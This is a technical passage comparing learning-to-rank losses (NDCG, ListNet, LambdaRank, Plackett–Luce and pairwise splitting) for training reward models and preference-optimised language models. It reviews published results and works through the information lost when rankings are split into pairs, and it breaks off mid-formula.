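A reward model scores responses to a prompt much as a search engine scores documents against a query, which it then shows in order of score. Search researchers were training neural networks to score documents by the mid-2000s, and several of their losses have since been used in work on language models.

RankNet, an early Microsoft search-ranking system, used the same logistic loss on pairs of documents that reward models use on pairs of responses. That loss treats every misordered pair alike, although most people look only at the first few results. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) gives an example in which the only two relevant pages rank 1st and 15th, so 13 irrelevant pages are wrongly placed above the second one. Moving the first page down to 4th and the second up to 10th reduces the misordered pairs from 13 to 11,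 but the searcher now has to get past three irrelevant pages to reach a relevant one.

### NDCG, a score for the whole list

Search researchers often measure a ranking by its normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives less credit to good results further down the list. Each item has a relevance grade $l$, typically from 0 to 4 in Burges's work. The item in place $i$ earns a gain of $2^{l_i}-1$, discounted by the logarithm of its place:

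$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{l_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)},\qquad \text{NDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}.$$

In the example with two relevant pages, NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44 while the number of misordered pairs improves.

The annotator ranked the four responses from the earlier sections in the order A, B, C, D. If their grades are 3, 2, 1 and 0, their gains are 7, 3, 1 and 0.

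| Order of the model's scores | Misordered pairs | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 1.00 |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 0.99 |
| A, C, B, D | 1 | 0.97 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.84 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 0.71 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 0.68 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | 0.55 |

Swapping the top two responses lowers NDCG about 20 times as much as swapping the bottom two. A reversed list still scores 0.55, so an NDCG of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

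NDCG doesn't work as a loss, because the model's scores affect it only by setting the order of the responses. In the worked example, the model gives responses A, B, C and D scores of 2, 0, 1 and −1, which puts C above B. Raising B's score from 0 to 0.99 leaves NDCG at 0.97, and raising it past C's score of 1 makes NDCG jump to 1. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Search researchers tried several ways around this.

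### ListNet and ListMLE

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued that training should use whole lists, because ranking is a prediction about a list. Their loss, ListNet, turns the grades into one probability distribution and the scores into another, then minimises the cross-entropy between them:

$$L_{\text{ListNet}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log q_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

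Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that response $i$ comes first under the Plackett–Luce model. The full method compares the probabilities of every possible order, but *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) notes that practitioners usually compare only the first-place probabilities to keep the computation feasible.

In the worked example, the grades give A, B, C and D targets of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the scores give 0.64, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.03. The derivative for each score is $q_i-p_i$, so ListNet raises B, lowers C and leaves A and D unchanged. Pairwise splitting and Plackett–Luce would both raise A further, but ListNet doesn't because the gap between the scores of A and D already matches the gap between their grades.

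This makes the size of the grades matter a great deal. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) gives the example of two items with grades of 2 and 1. Scores of 20 and 1 rank them correctly but have a loss of 5.11, while scores of 1 and 2 rank them incorrectly and have a loss of only 1.04. The connection to NDCG is also weak, because according to *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019), it has been established only when every item is either relevant or irrelevant.

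ListMLE, from 2008, is the Plackett–Luce loss under another name. It needs only the order of the responses and, as the earlier comparison showed, doesn't penalise mistakes at the top of the list more than those lower down.

### Weighting pairs by their effect on NDCG

Burges, Ragno and Le (2006), in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, noticed that training doesn't need a loss at all, only a gradient. They tried ten rules for how hard to push each document up or down and kept the one that worked best on web-search data. It takes the push from the ordinary pair loss and multiplies it by the amount NDCG would change if the two items swapped places:

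$$\Delta_{ij}=\frac{|G_i-G_j|}{\text{best DCG}}\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where $G$ is the gain and $\tau$ is the item's place in the model's current order. This method is called LambdaRank. The same paper also groups the pairs from each list, as InstructGPT's developers did 16 years later. This made RankNet training on web data 5 to 8 times faster.

For the worked example, the weights are as follows.

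| Pair (winner first) | Push with equal weights | Change in NDCG if swapped | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.119 | 0.213 | 0.025 |
| A, C | 0.269 | 0.236 | 0.063 |
| A, D | 0.047 | 0.424 | 0.020 |
| B, C | 0.731 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| B, D | 0.269 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| C, D | 0.119 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

The misordered pair, B–C, provides 47% of the total push with equal weights and 15% with LambdaRank. Under LambdaRank, B's score barely moves, because the upward push from beating C and D almost exactly cancels the downward push from losing to A. The loss mostly lowers C and raises A, although A is already first. It would still correct the order eventually, but most of the push goes toward widening A's lead.

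The weights depend on the model's order as well as the annotator's. If the model wrongly put D first, the pairs containing D would get large weights until D's score came down.

### Smoothing NDCG

Another approach is to replace NDCG with a smooth function that resembles it. ApproxNDCG estimates each response's place as 1 plus the probabilities that each of the others beats it:

$$\hat\tau_i=1+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(\alpha(r_j-r_i)\big).$$

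With $\alpha=1$, the estimated places of A, C, B and D are 1.44, 2.12, 2.88 and 3.56, and the smoothed NDCG is 0.81 instead of the true 0.97. A larger $\alpha$ brings the estimate closer to the true value but also brings back the flatness between jumps that smoothing was meant to remove.

NeuralNDCG replaces exact sorting with a smooth approximation. It computes the probability that each response belongs at each rank and uses these probabilities as weights to average the gains. A temperature controls how sharp the sorting is.

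Neither function ties score gaps to the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another. Once the order is right and the gaps are wide enough, widening them further barely changes the loss, so one response may end up 2 points above another or 20. This is fine for a search engine, which shows only the order.

### Inventing grades from ranks

Pairwise splitting and ListMLE need only the order of the responses. ListNet, LambdaRank and the smoothed versions of NDCG also need a grade for each response. UltraFeedback has scores that can serve as grades, but most human rankings come without them, so a developer would have to make them up, for example by giving the best of nine responses an 8 and the worst a 0.

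Any grades that keep the order are valid, but the choice affects the trained model. With grades from 8 to 0, the best response has 51% of the total gain, and LambdaRank gives a swap of the top two about 3,270 times the weight of a swap of the bottom two. Dividing the grades by 8 reduces that ratio to 47. ListNet is just as sensitive to the scale of the grades. Dividing the grades 3, 2, 1, 0 by 3 flattens its targets to 0.38, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14. Multiplying the original grades by ten puts nearly all the probability on the best response, which turns ListNet into the loss for top-choice labels. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2021) uses this sensitivity deliberately, with a temperature that moves the targets between the two extremes.

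Evenly spaced grades also imply that the responses are evenly spaced in quality. Liu and colleagues criticise losses that use only the order for treating labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. But when they had only human ranks, they graded each response by the share of the list it beat, counting the response itself as half a win. Every list of three then gets 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, whether the responses were far apart in quality or nearly tied.

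The harm from invented grades depends on the loss. Suppose annotators rank three responses according to the Plackett–Luce model, with true scores of 1, 0 and −1, and a developer grades each ranking 2, 1, 0. With unlimited rankings, ListNet would learn gaps of 0.51 and 0.58 between adjacent responses, where both should be 1. With LambdaRank's weights, the best-to-middle pairs give a gap of 1.07, the middle-to-worst pairs 1.03, and the best-to-worst pairs 2.16 instead of 2. Invented grades distort LambdaRank much less because it uses them only to weight each pair.

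Taking grades from an AI model avoids having to invent them, but those grades can also be wrong. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, study how to train on lists when the ranking labels are uncertain.

### Whether a reward model should favour the top

Some developers use a reward model only to pick the best of many sampled responses, so the order of the rejected responses doesn't matter to them. NDCG seems to suit this use if the top responses in each training list are about as good as the best samples. But the best of four training responses may be mediocre compared with the best of 64 samples, and NDCG may then emphasize a lower range of quality than the one in which the reward model is used.

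Reinforcement learning uses more of the scale than search ranking does. Early in training, the policy writes many poor responses and improves by learning which are slightly better. A reward model that swaps C and D loses only 1% of its NDCG, but it would push a policy that writes mostly such responses in the wrong direction. NDCG also ignores the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which affect how strongly the policy learns from each response.

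On the other hand, policies tend to exploit bad responses that the reward model scores too highly, and LambdaRank puts large weights on those. It's not obvious which effect would be larger. The experiments so far applied these losses directly to the policy, so they don't settle the question.

### LiPO's results

In such experiments there is no separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began:

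$$r_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. Raising the score of a response therefore makes the policy more likely to write it.

*LiPO* (Liu et al., 2024) compared seven losses this way, using a 770-million-parameter model, small by current standards, and lists of eight responses. An 11-billion-parameter reward model produced the labels. The table shows how often each of two AI judges, the labelling model itself and Google's PaLM 2, preferred the trained policy's output to the dataset's reference text.

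| Loss | Summaries: labelling model | Summaries: PaLM 2 | Dialogue: labelling model | Dialogue: PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| ListMLE (Plackett–Luce) | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaRank weights | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |
| ListNet-style softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, LambdaRank beat equal weights by 3.1 points for dialogue and 1.2 points for summaries, though the confidence intervals for summaries overlap. Human raters chose LambdaRank's summaries 40% of the time, compared with 19% for equal weights and 16% for ListMLE. For dialogue, the figures were closer, at 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, again judged by PaLM 2, LambdaRank's gain over equal weights was 1.4 points for summaries and 1.0 for dialogue.

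ListNet may have performed poorly more because of the labels than because of the loss. Liu and colleagues divided each label by the sum of the labels instead of using a softmax. If the labelling model gives every pairwise preference a probability of 0 or 1, the best of eight responses gets a target only 1.15 times as large as the second-best. The loss is then lowest when the scores of the top two responses differ by 0.14 and those of the bottom two by 1.1, whereas a search engine needs the larger gap at the top.

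### Training on NDCG directly

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, report larger gains. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on lists of eight dialogue responses. GPT-4 judged its answers better than the dataset's preferred ones 42.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for LiPO and 33.9% for equally weighted pairs.

But they had also changed the formula for the score by adding a margin that depends on rank. With the usual formula, their NDCG loss reached 38.3%, and its lead over LiPO was within the margin of error. The new formula alone lifted PiRank, another ranking loss, from 26.1% to 42.4%, so the formula change probably explains much of the headline result.

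*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) used NeuralNDCG with the ordinary score formula. Despite the title, the labels came from a reward model, ArmoRM, which scored eight responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The table gives win rates for trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) against the starting model. The judges were ArmoRM, a different reward model, and GPT-4 Turbo, which judged answers to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark.

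| Loss | ArmoRM | Other reward model | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG | 75.6% | 74.3% | 61.3% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 74.4% | 73.0% | 59.6% |
| ListMLE | 74.8% | 72.5% | 59.8% |
| LambdaRank weights | 72.7% | 71.8% | 60.4% |

NeuralNDCG came first with every judge, but the margins are small. With 805 prompts, each of GPT-4 Turbo's figures has a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way. When people compared responses directly, NeuralNDCG beat equally weighted pairs 55% of the time and LiPO 54% of the time, in roughly 100 comparisons each, so these results are compatible with no difference. In an earlier preprint of the same work, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), NeuralNDCG averaged 80.85% over four evaluations with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and LambdaRank averaged 80.71%.

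ApproxNDCG did less well. The 2025 paper reports that it averaged 59.33% on a 500-million-parameter model, second among the listwise methods, but the four scores listed for ApproxNDCG average 58.54%, slightly below equally weighted pairs.

Their variations suggest that emphasizing the top of the list may not be what helps. When they counted only the first four places of each list of eight, the win rate on the small model fell from 64.3% to 61.9%, so the lower half of the list was useful. Replacing the exponential gain with a linear one made little difference. Zhou and colleagues tried four discounts, from gentle to very steep, and the results stayed between 40.4% and 43.4%, with margins of error of 4 to 5 points. Zhao, Wang and Yin found that performance tended to fall as the approximation of true NDCG became more accurate.

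### Why a separate reward model may not gain as much

Zhao, Wang and Yin suggest that pairwise losses are worse because they treat good responses as negative examples whenever a better one is in the list. This can make the policy less likely to generate those good responses. A separate reward model only scores responses, so it should score the second-best response lower than the best. If this explanation is right, much of the advantage over pairwise losses would disappear when the loss is used to train a reward model.

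Another problem is that only one of these comparisons, Liu and colleagues' test on OpenAssistant, used human rankings. A labelling model like ArmoRM scores every response and always gives the same response the same score, whereas people who rank responses give no scores and often disagree. In the OpenAssistant test, which had three responses per prompt, LambdaRank's win rate was 27.1%, against 25.5% for equally weighted pairs, a difference of two or three prompts out of 155.

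A developer with a good labelling model already has a reward model. Training a second model on the first one's rankings would mostly copy it, and ordinary regression on the grades could do that without discarding how far apart they are.

When the model that labelled the training data also judges the policies, the comparison favours whichever loss best reproduces that model's preferences. Liu and colleagues also used their labelling model to choose which version of each policy to test, so LambdaRank's lead with that judge partly measures how well the policy learned the judge's preferences. The PaLM 2 and human evaluations are better evidence, but they measure the quality of the policy's writing, which can improve without the scores becoming more accurate.

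Zhao, Wang and Yin counted the pairs that the starting model had in the wrong order and training corrected, which is the evidence closest to reward-model accuracy. NeuralNDCG corrected more of these pairs than equally weighted pairs or LiPO did. They also offer a proof that NDCG-based training should correct more pairs, but it assumes that such training is more likely to raise the better response relative to the worse one, which is most of what they set out to prove. The count is more persuasive, though they again took ArmoRM's order as the correct one.

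## How much information splitting a ranking into pairs loses

Splitting a ranking into pairs discards no data, because the pairs are enough to reconstruct the ranking. But if the Bradley–Terry loss combines the pairs badly, the scores will be less accurate than the rankings allow. When annotators rank as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, the Plackett–Luce loss gives the most accurate scores possible from a large set of rankings. Its advantage over splitting is small for lists of four to nine responses.

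### Two estimators in a linear model

Zhu and colleagues compared the two losses mathematically, using a simplified reward model:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi$ turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into $d$ fixed numbers, called features, and $\theta$ holds the $d$ weights to be learned. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only the final layer. Annotators rank $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, and their rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model with true weights $\theta^*$. The estimator $\hat\theta_K$ minimises the Plackett–Luce loss, and $\hat\theta_2$ minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs within each ranking.

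The error measure, written $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma$, is the root-mean-square error in the score gap between two responses to the same prompt, averaged over all the pairs in the data. Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \|\hat\theta_2-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

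These versions omit a regularisation term that matters only if the data leave some of the weights undetermined. $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$, which each theorem defines slightly differently, shrinks as the allowed range of scores widens. Both errors go to zero as the number of rankings grows, and quadrupling that number halves either bound.

The factor $K^4$ appears only in the bound for the Plackett–Luce loss. If the constants were the same, this factor would make that bound 16 times as large as the one for splitting when each ranking has four responses, and 81 times as large when it has nine. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, and a loose proof can give a large bound for an accurate estimator, so this difference doesn't show that splitting is more accurate. Zhu and colleagues think the difference comes from a loose analysis of the Plackett–Luce loss.

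This loss is harder to analyse because the annotator's order determines which responses remain at each stage, and so affects how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The proof of Theorem 4.1 allows for the worst possible order. The split loss has the same curvature for every order.

Other work suggests that the $K^4$ comes from the proof. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, studied a simpler problem in which each item has its own score and there are no features. When random sets of items are ranked, their bounds for the two losses depend on ranking length in the same way. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that guarantees like Theorem 4.1 don't improve, or even get worse, as rankings get longer, although longer rankings contain more information.

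Theorem 4.3 compares the estimators more directly, by giving the distribution of their errors when $n$ is large:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_K-\theta^*)\to N(0,\;I^{-1}),\qquad \sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_2-\theta^*)\to N(0,\;Q^{-1}JQ^{-1}).$$

$I$ is the Fisher information, the average curvature of the Plackett–Luce loss at the true weights. More information means smaller errors in the estimated weights. For the split loss, $Q$ is the average curvature and $J$ is the variance of the gradient from one ranking. By a standard result in statistics, weights estimated with the split loss can't have a smaller variance than weights estimated with the Plackett–Luce loss, so the Plackett–Luce loss is at least as efficient.

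The published formula for $I$ counts each pair of responses twice because it omits a factor of ½ that appears in the paper's appendix. Without this factor, the formula gives the two estimators different variances for $K=2$, even though the estimators are identical in that case.

### The simulation

Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data. They drew features and true weights at random from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both estimators. Both errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The Plackett–Luce estimator had the smaller error, and the gap was larger for nine responses than for four.

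The experiment used no language model or human judgments. The rankings came from the Plackett–Luce model that one of the estimators assumes, so the simulation confirms the theorem but doesn't test whether it holds for human rankings.

More accurate scores do not guarantee a better policy either. In another of the paper's examples, four responses have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Annotators compare the first two many times, but they compare the second with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the worse response. If it does, the fitted model usually gives its highest score to one of the two worst responses, however often annotators compare those two with each other. Zhu and colleagues propose lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. Switching to the Plackett–Luce loss doesn't solve the problem, because a pair is already a ranking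 of two responses.

### Why splitting still finds the right scores

Splitting a ranking into pairs wrongly treats the pairs as independent, which is why *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) calls the result a pseudo-likelihood. The estimates still converge to the true scores.

This works because the Bradley–Terry probability is still correct for each pair on its own, so the pair's average loss is lowest when the score gap is correct. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other, so the true scores also minimise the average total loss. Zhu and colleagues show that this holds for nonlinear reward functions too. If a neural network could represent the true reward function, that function would also minimise the network's split loss given unlimited rankings.

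Han and Xu (2023) explain this another way in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*. If each item has its own score, the split loss is lowest when every item's average predicted place equals its average observed place. For example, if A finishes in place 1.4 on average, the fitted scores will also predict 1.4. With unlimited data, the true scores would meet this condition whether or not the pairs are independent.

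The argument needs complete rankings, because splitting some partial rankings gives the wrong scores, as Khetan and Oh note.

### Where the information goes

Suppose an annotator ranks three equally good responses, A, B and C. Before we see the ranking, A has a 1/2 chance of beating C. If we learn that A beat B, the chance rises to 2/3, because the win suggests that the annotator judged A favourably. Splitting the ranking into pairs treats A's wins over B and C as independent evidence.

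The most obvious consequence of treating pairs from the same ranking as independent is overconfidence. With $K$ equally good responses, the variance of the number of wins for any one of them is $(K+1)/3$ times what it would be if the pairs were independent. For nine responses, the factor is 3.3, so standard errors that assume independence would be too small by a factor of 1.8. This affects only estimates of uncertainty, which most developers of reward models don't compute.

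Splitting also gives the wrong relative weight to different places in the ranking, which makes the scores less accurate. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a response's score up or down when four responses have equal scores.

| Place in the ranking | Push from splitting | Push from Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| Second | +0.50 | +0.42 |
| Third | −0.50 | −0.08 |
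| Fourth | −1.50 | −1.08 |

These numbers come from the gradients derived earlier. Under Plackett–Luce, for example, the first response gets $1-\tfrac14$ and the last gets $-\tfrac14-\tfrac13-\tfrac12$.

Splitting treats every step down the ranking as equally informative. Under Plackett–Luce, the step from third to fourth place counts three times as much as the step from first to second (1.00 against 0.33).

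The uneven steps are correct if the model holds, because finishing last is then stronger evidence that a response is bad than finishing first is that it is good. If one response is 2 points worse than three equally good ones, it still comes first 4.3% of the time. If it is 2 points better than the other three, it comes last only 0.7% of the time. The difference arises because Gumbel noise produces large positive errors more often than large negative ones.

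### The size of the loss for equally good responses

We can calculate the information loss in a simple case, where annotators repeatedly rank the same $K$ equally good responses. Only the differences between scores matter, so the scores can be wrong in $K-1$ independent directions. By symmetry, the information is the same in each direction, so it equals the total divided by $K-1$.

Start with the Plackett–Luce loss. At a stage with $m$ responses left, the annotator picks each with probability $1/m$. Whether a given response is picked has variance $\frac1m\left(1-\frac1m\right)$, and adding this up over the $m$ responses gives $1-\frac1m$, the total information from the stage. The stages run from $m=K$ down to $m=2$, so the ranking as a whole provides

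$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)=K-H_K,\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K.$$

The information per direction is

$$I=\frac{K-H_K}{K-1}.$$

For the split loss, we need its curvature and the variance of its gradient. Each pair adds $\sigma(0)(1-\sigma(0))=\frac14$ to the curvature for both of its responses. Each of the $K$ responses belongs to $K-1$ pairs, so the total is $K(K-1)/4$, and the curvature per direction is $Q=K/4$.

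The gradient for each response is its expected number of wins minus its actual number. Every number of wins from 0 to $K-1$ is equally likely, which gives a variance of $(K^2-1)/12$. Adding this up over $K$ responses and dividing by $K-1$ directions gives $J=K(K+1)/12$. The variance of the estimate is $J/Q^2$, so the information per direction is

$$\frac{Q^2}{J}=\frac{K^2/16}{K(K+1)/12}=\frac{3K}{4(K+1)}.$$

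Dividing this by the Plackett–Luce figure gives the share of the information that splitting keeps:

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}.$$

For four responses, $H_4$ is 2.083, so the information per direction is $1.917/3=0.639$ with the Plackett–Luce loss and $12/20=0.600$ with splitting. The last column below shows how many more rankings splitting needs to match the accuracy of Plackett–Luce.

| Responses | Plackett–Luce | Splitting | Share kept | Extra rankings needed |
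|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 96.4% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 93.9% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.735 | 0.656 | 89.3% | 11.9% |
| 9 | 0.771 | 0.675 | 87.5% | 14.3% |
| Very many | 1.000 | 0.750 | 75.0% | 33.3% |

Even for nine responses, splitting the ranking into pairs makes the typical error in a score only 7% larger, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the information.

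Published formulas give the same results. The information matrix in Hajek and colleagues' proof reduces to $(K-H_K)/(K-1)$ per direction when all scores are equal, and Han and Xu's variance formulas reduce to the same ratio between the two losses.

Han and Xu's simulations also gave a result close to the calculated one, although the items' scores were not quite equal. They used up to 1,000 items with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, ranked in groups of five. With 1,000 items, the average standard deviation of an estimated score was 0.130 with splitting and 0.124 with the Plackett–Luce loss. Splitting therefore kept about 91% of the information, compared with 92% in the calculation. In a related experiment, the largest error among all the items was smaller with splitting in about one run in five, so the method that is better on average is not always better on a particular dataset.

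Other ways of simplifying a ranking lose far more information. Recording only the winner keeps 39% of the information in a ranking of four responses and 14% in a ranking of nine. Another method is to divide the responses at random into pairs that don't overlap. Hajek and colleagues show that this makes the comparisons independent, but it gives only two pairs from a ranking of four and four pairs from a ranking of nine, which keeps 52% and 32% of the information.

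In their simulation with 1,024 items, replacing complete rankings with non-overlapping pairs raised the mean squared error about fourfold when the items had equal scores and about sixfold when scores ranged from −2 to 2. Using all the pairs and wrongly treating them as independent is much better than discarding most of them.

### When the responses differ in quality

Unequal scores give other values, and the loss is no longer the same for every gap. For three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and −1, the same method gives these results:

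| Score gap | Share of information kept |
|---|---|
| Best to middle | 99.5% |
| Middle to worst | 91.4% |
| Best to worst | 95.0% |

If all three were equally good, each figure would be 96.4%. In this example, splitting estimates the gap between the two best responses almost as well as Plackett–Luce, and most of the loss is at the bottom of the list. A developer who uses the reward model only to choose among good responses may therefore lose less than the average figure.

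### Rankings of different lengths

When a dataset mixes rankings of different lengths, the weight of each ranking can matter more than the choice between the two losses. InstructGPT's averaging gives every ranking the same weight.

We can extend the calculation to a linear reward model whose responses have random features and roughly equal scores. Each ranking should get a weight proportional to its curvature divided by the variance of its gradient:

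$$\frac{Q}{J}=\frac{K/4}{K(K+1)/12}=\frac{3}{K+1}.$$

The best choice is therefore to sum each ranking's pair losses and divide by $K+1$. Hajek and colleagues divide by $K-1$ to balance rankings of different lengths, which is nearly the same. The table assumes equal numbers of rankings of each length from 4 to 9 responses. It compares each method with the plain Plackett–Luce loss, summed over all rankings.

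| Treatment of each ranking's pair losses | Share of information kept |
|---|---|
| Averaged over the pairs | 78.0% |
| Summed | 86.1% |
| Summed and divided by $K-1$ | 88.8% |
| Summed and divided by $K+1$ | 89.5% |

Averaging discards 22% of the information, about half of it because of the weights rather than the splitting. Weighting can also weaken the Plackett–Luce loss. Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of stages keeps 89.8% of the information, which removes most of the advantage over a well-weighted split loss.

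Han and Xu's results agree with the figure for plain sums. In one simulation, they used equal numbers of rankings with three, four, five and six items and added up all the pair losses. With 200 items, the standard deviations were 0.131 for splitting and 0.124 for Plackett–Luce, so splitting kept about 90% of the information, as the calculation predicts for that mix.

These weights are best only if annotators rank long lists as carefully as short ones.

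### From fixed features to a trained network

Theorems 4.1 to 4.3 apply to a model with fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's features could change during training and leave this case open, which is a large gap in the theory. The asymptotic comparison needs many more rankings than parameters, while InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on rankings for 33,207 prompts. With so many parameters, many settings can fit the same rankings, and the loss alone doesn't determine which one training will find.

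The paper also includes an error bound for nonlinear rewards trained on pairs, but part of that bound remains no matter how much data there is, unless the reward is linear in its weights. Neural reward models may still converge, but the theory doesn't establish how fast they converge or which loss is better for them.

The theorems also differ from reward model training in that their estimators minimise their losses completely. Reward models are often trained on each ranking only once, and training stops well before the minimum, so the result depends on how reliably each gradient points in the right direction.

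The efficiency ratio is still informative near the start of training, when the model gives all responses similar scores. If the true scores are also close together, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a single gradient is proportional to $I$ for Plackett–Luce and to $Q^2/J$ for splitting. For a ranking of nine responses, the ratio for splitting is then 87.5% of the ratio for Plackett–Luce. Later in training, this percentage depends on the scores, the optimiser and the features the network has learned.

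The calculation also covers only the random error in rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model. If annotators rank in some other way, the extra weight that the Plackett–Luce loss gives to the bottom of the list may be a disadvantage. A real reward model also makes errors because it was trained on too few kinds of prompt or learned misleading features. Most of these errors occur with either loss, so the difference between the losses is a smaller part of the total error.

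In practice, the loss from splitting may be hard to detect. Suppose doubling the number of rankings would raise a reward model's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Splitting rankings of nine responses into pairs is like having 12.5% fewer rankings, which would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. A benchmark with a few thousand pairs could not reliably detect a difference that small.

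## Whether longer rankings reduce the data needed

A developer can measure the amount of data by counting the rankings requested from annotators, the responses they read, or the pairs that the rankings imply. Counting requests overstates the advantage of long rankings, because a ranking of nine responses counts the same as a ranking of two. Counting implied pairs understates it, because the pairs from one ranking overlap. The number of responses read better reflects the annotators' effort. For the same amount of reading, rankings of four to nine responses carry about 1.9 to 2.7 times as much information as separate pairs, if people rank long lists as carefully as short ones.

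### How many pairs a ranking is worth

By the calculation in the previous section, a ranking of $K$ equally good responses carries $K-H_K$ units of information in total, and a single pair carries $2-1.5=0.5$. One ranking is therefore worth

$$2(K-H_K)$$

independent pairs. That is 3.8 for a ranking of four, which implies 6 pairs, and 12.3 for a ranking of nine, which implies 36.

| Responses | Implied pairs | Worth in independent pairs | Worth per response read | Advantage over pairs for the same reading |
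|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.37 | 2.7 |
| Very many | | | 2.00 | 4.0 |

These figures are for the Plackett–Luce loss. With pairwise splitting, rankings of four and nine are worth 3.6 and 10.8 pairs.

Most of the gain comes from the first few responses added to a pair. Lists of four give nearly twice as much information per response read as pairs do, and going from four to nine adds another 43%.

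For the same number of responses read, longer lists also cover fewer prompts. Annotators who read 36,000 responses could judge 18,000 pairs or rank 4,000 lists of nine. The lists are worth about 49,000 pairs, but they cover 4,000 prompts instead of 18,000. The 49,000 figure assumes that responses to one prompt differ in as many ways as responses to different prompts do. If nine answers to a coding question differ mainly in whether the code runs, ranking them teaches the reward model little about tone.

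### Longer lists change the constant, not the rate

Hajek and colleagues studied $n$ items, each with its own score, and $m$ people who each rank $k$ items chosen at random. They proved that no method can estimate the scores reliably unless $mk$, the total number of items read, is at least of order $n$. About $n\log n$ is enough. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to

$$\frac{n^2\log n}{mk},$$

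so the number of rankings and their length matter only through their product. For a fixed amount of reading, longer lists can lower the error by a constant factor but cannot make it shrink at a faster rate.

That factor has a ceiling, which follows from the way Hajek and colleagues found a lower limit on the error. They supposed that an oracle reveals the noisy score behind each item's place in the ranking. Even with this extra information, each response read would be worth only two pairs, which is the basis for the last row of the table. In their simulation, the fourfold difference between complete rankings and non-overlapping pairs matches this ceiling. The difference grew to about sixfold when the items varied more in quality, probably because many random pairs then have a predictable winner, while a long ranking still contains many close comparisons.

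### Naming only the winner

Labels that name only the best response don't have this advantage. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, considered an algorithm that repeatedly picks $k$ of $n$ items and learns which one wins. Its goal is to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an item that would beat the best one more than $\frac12-\epsilon$ of the time. In the worst case, it needs a number of rounds of order

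$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta,$$

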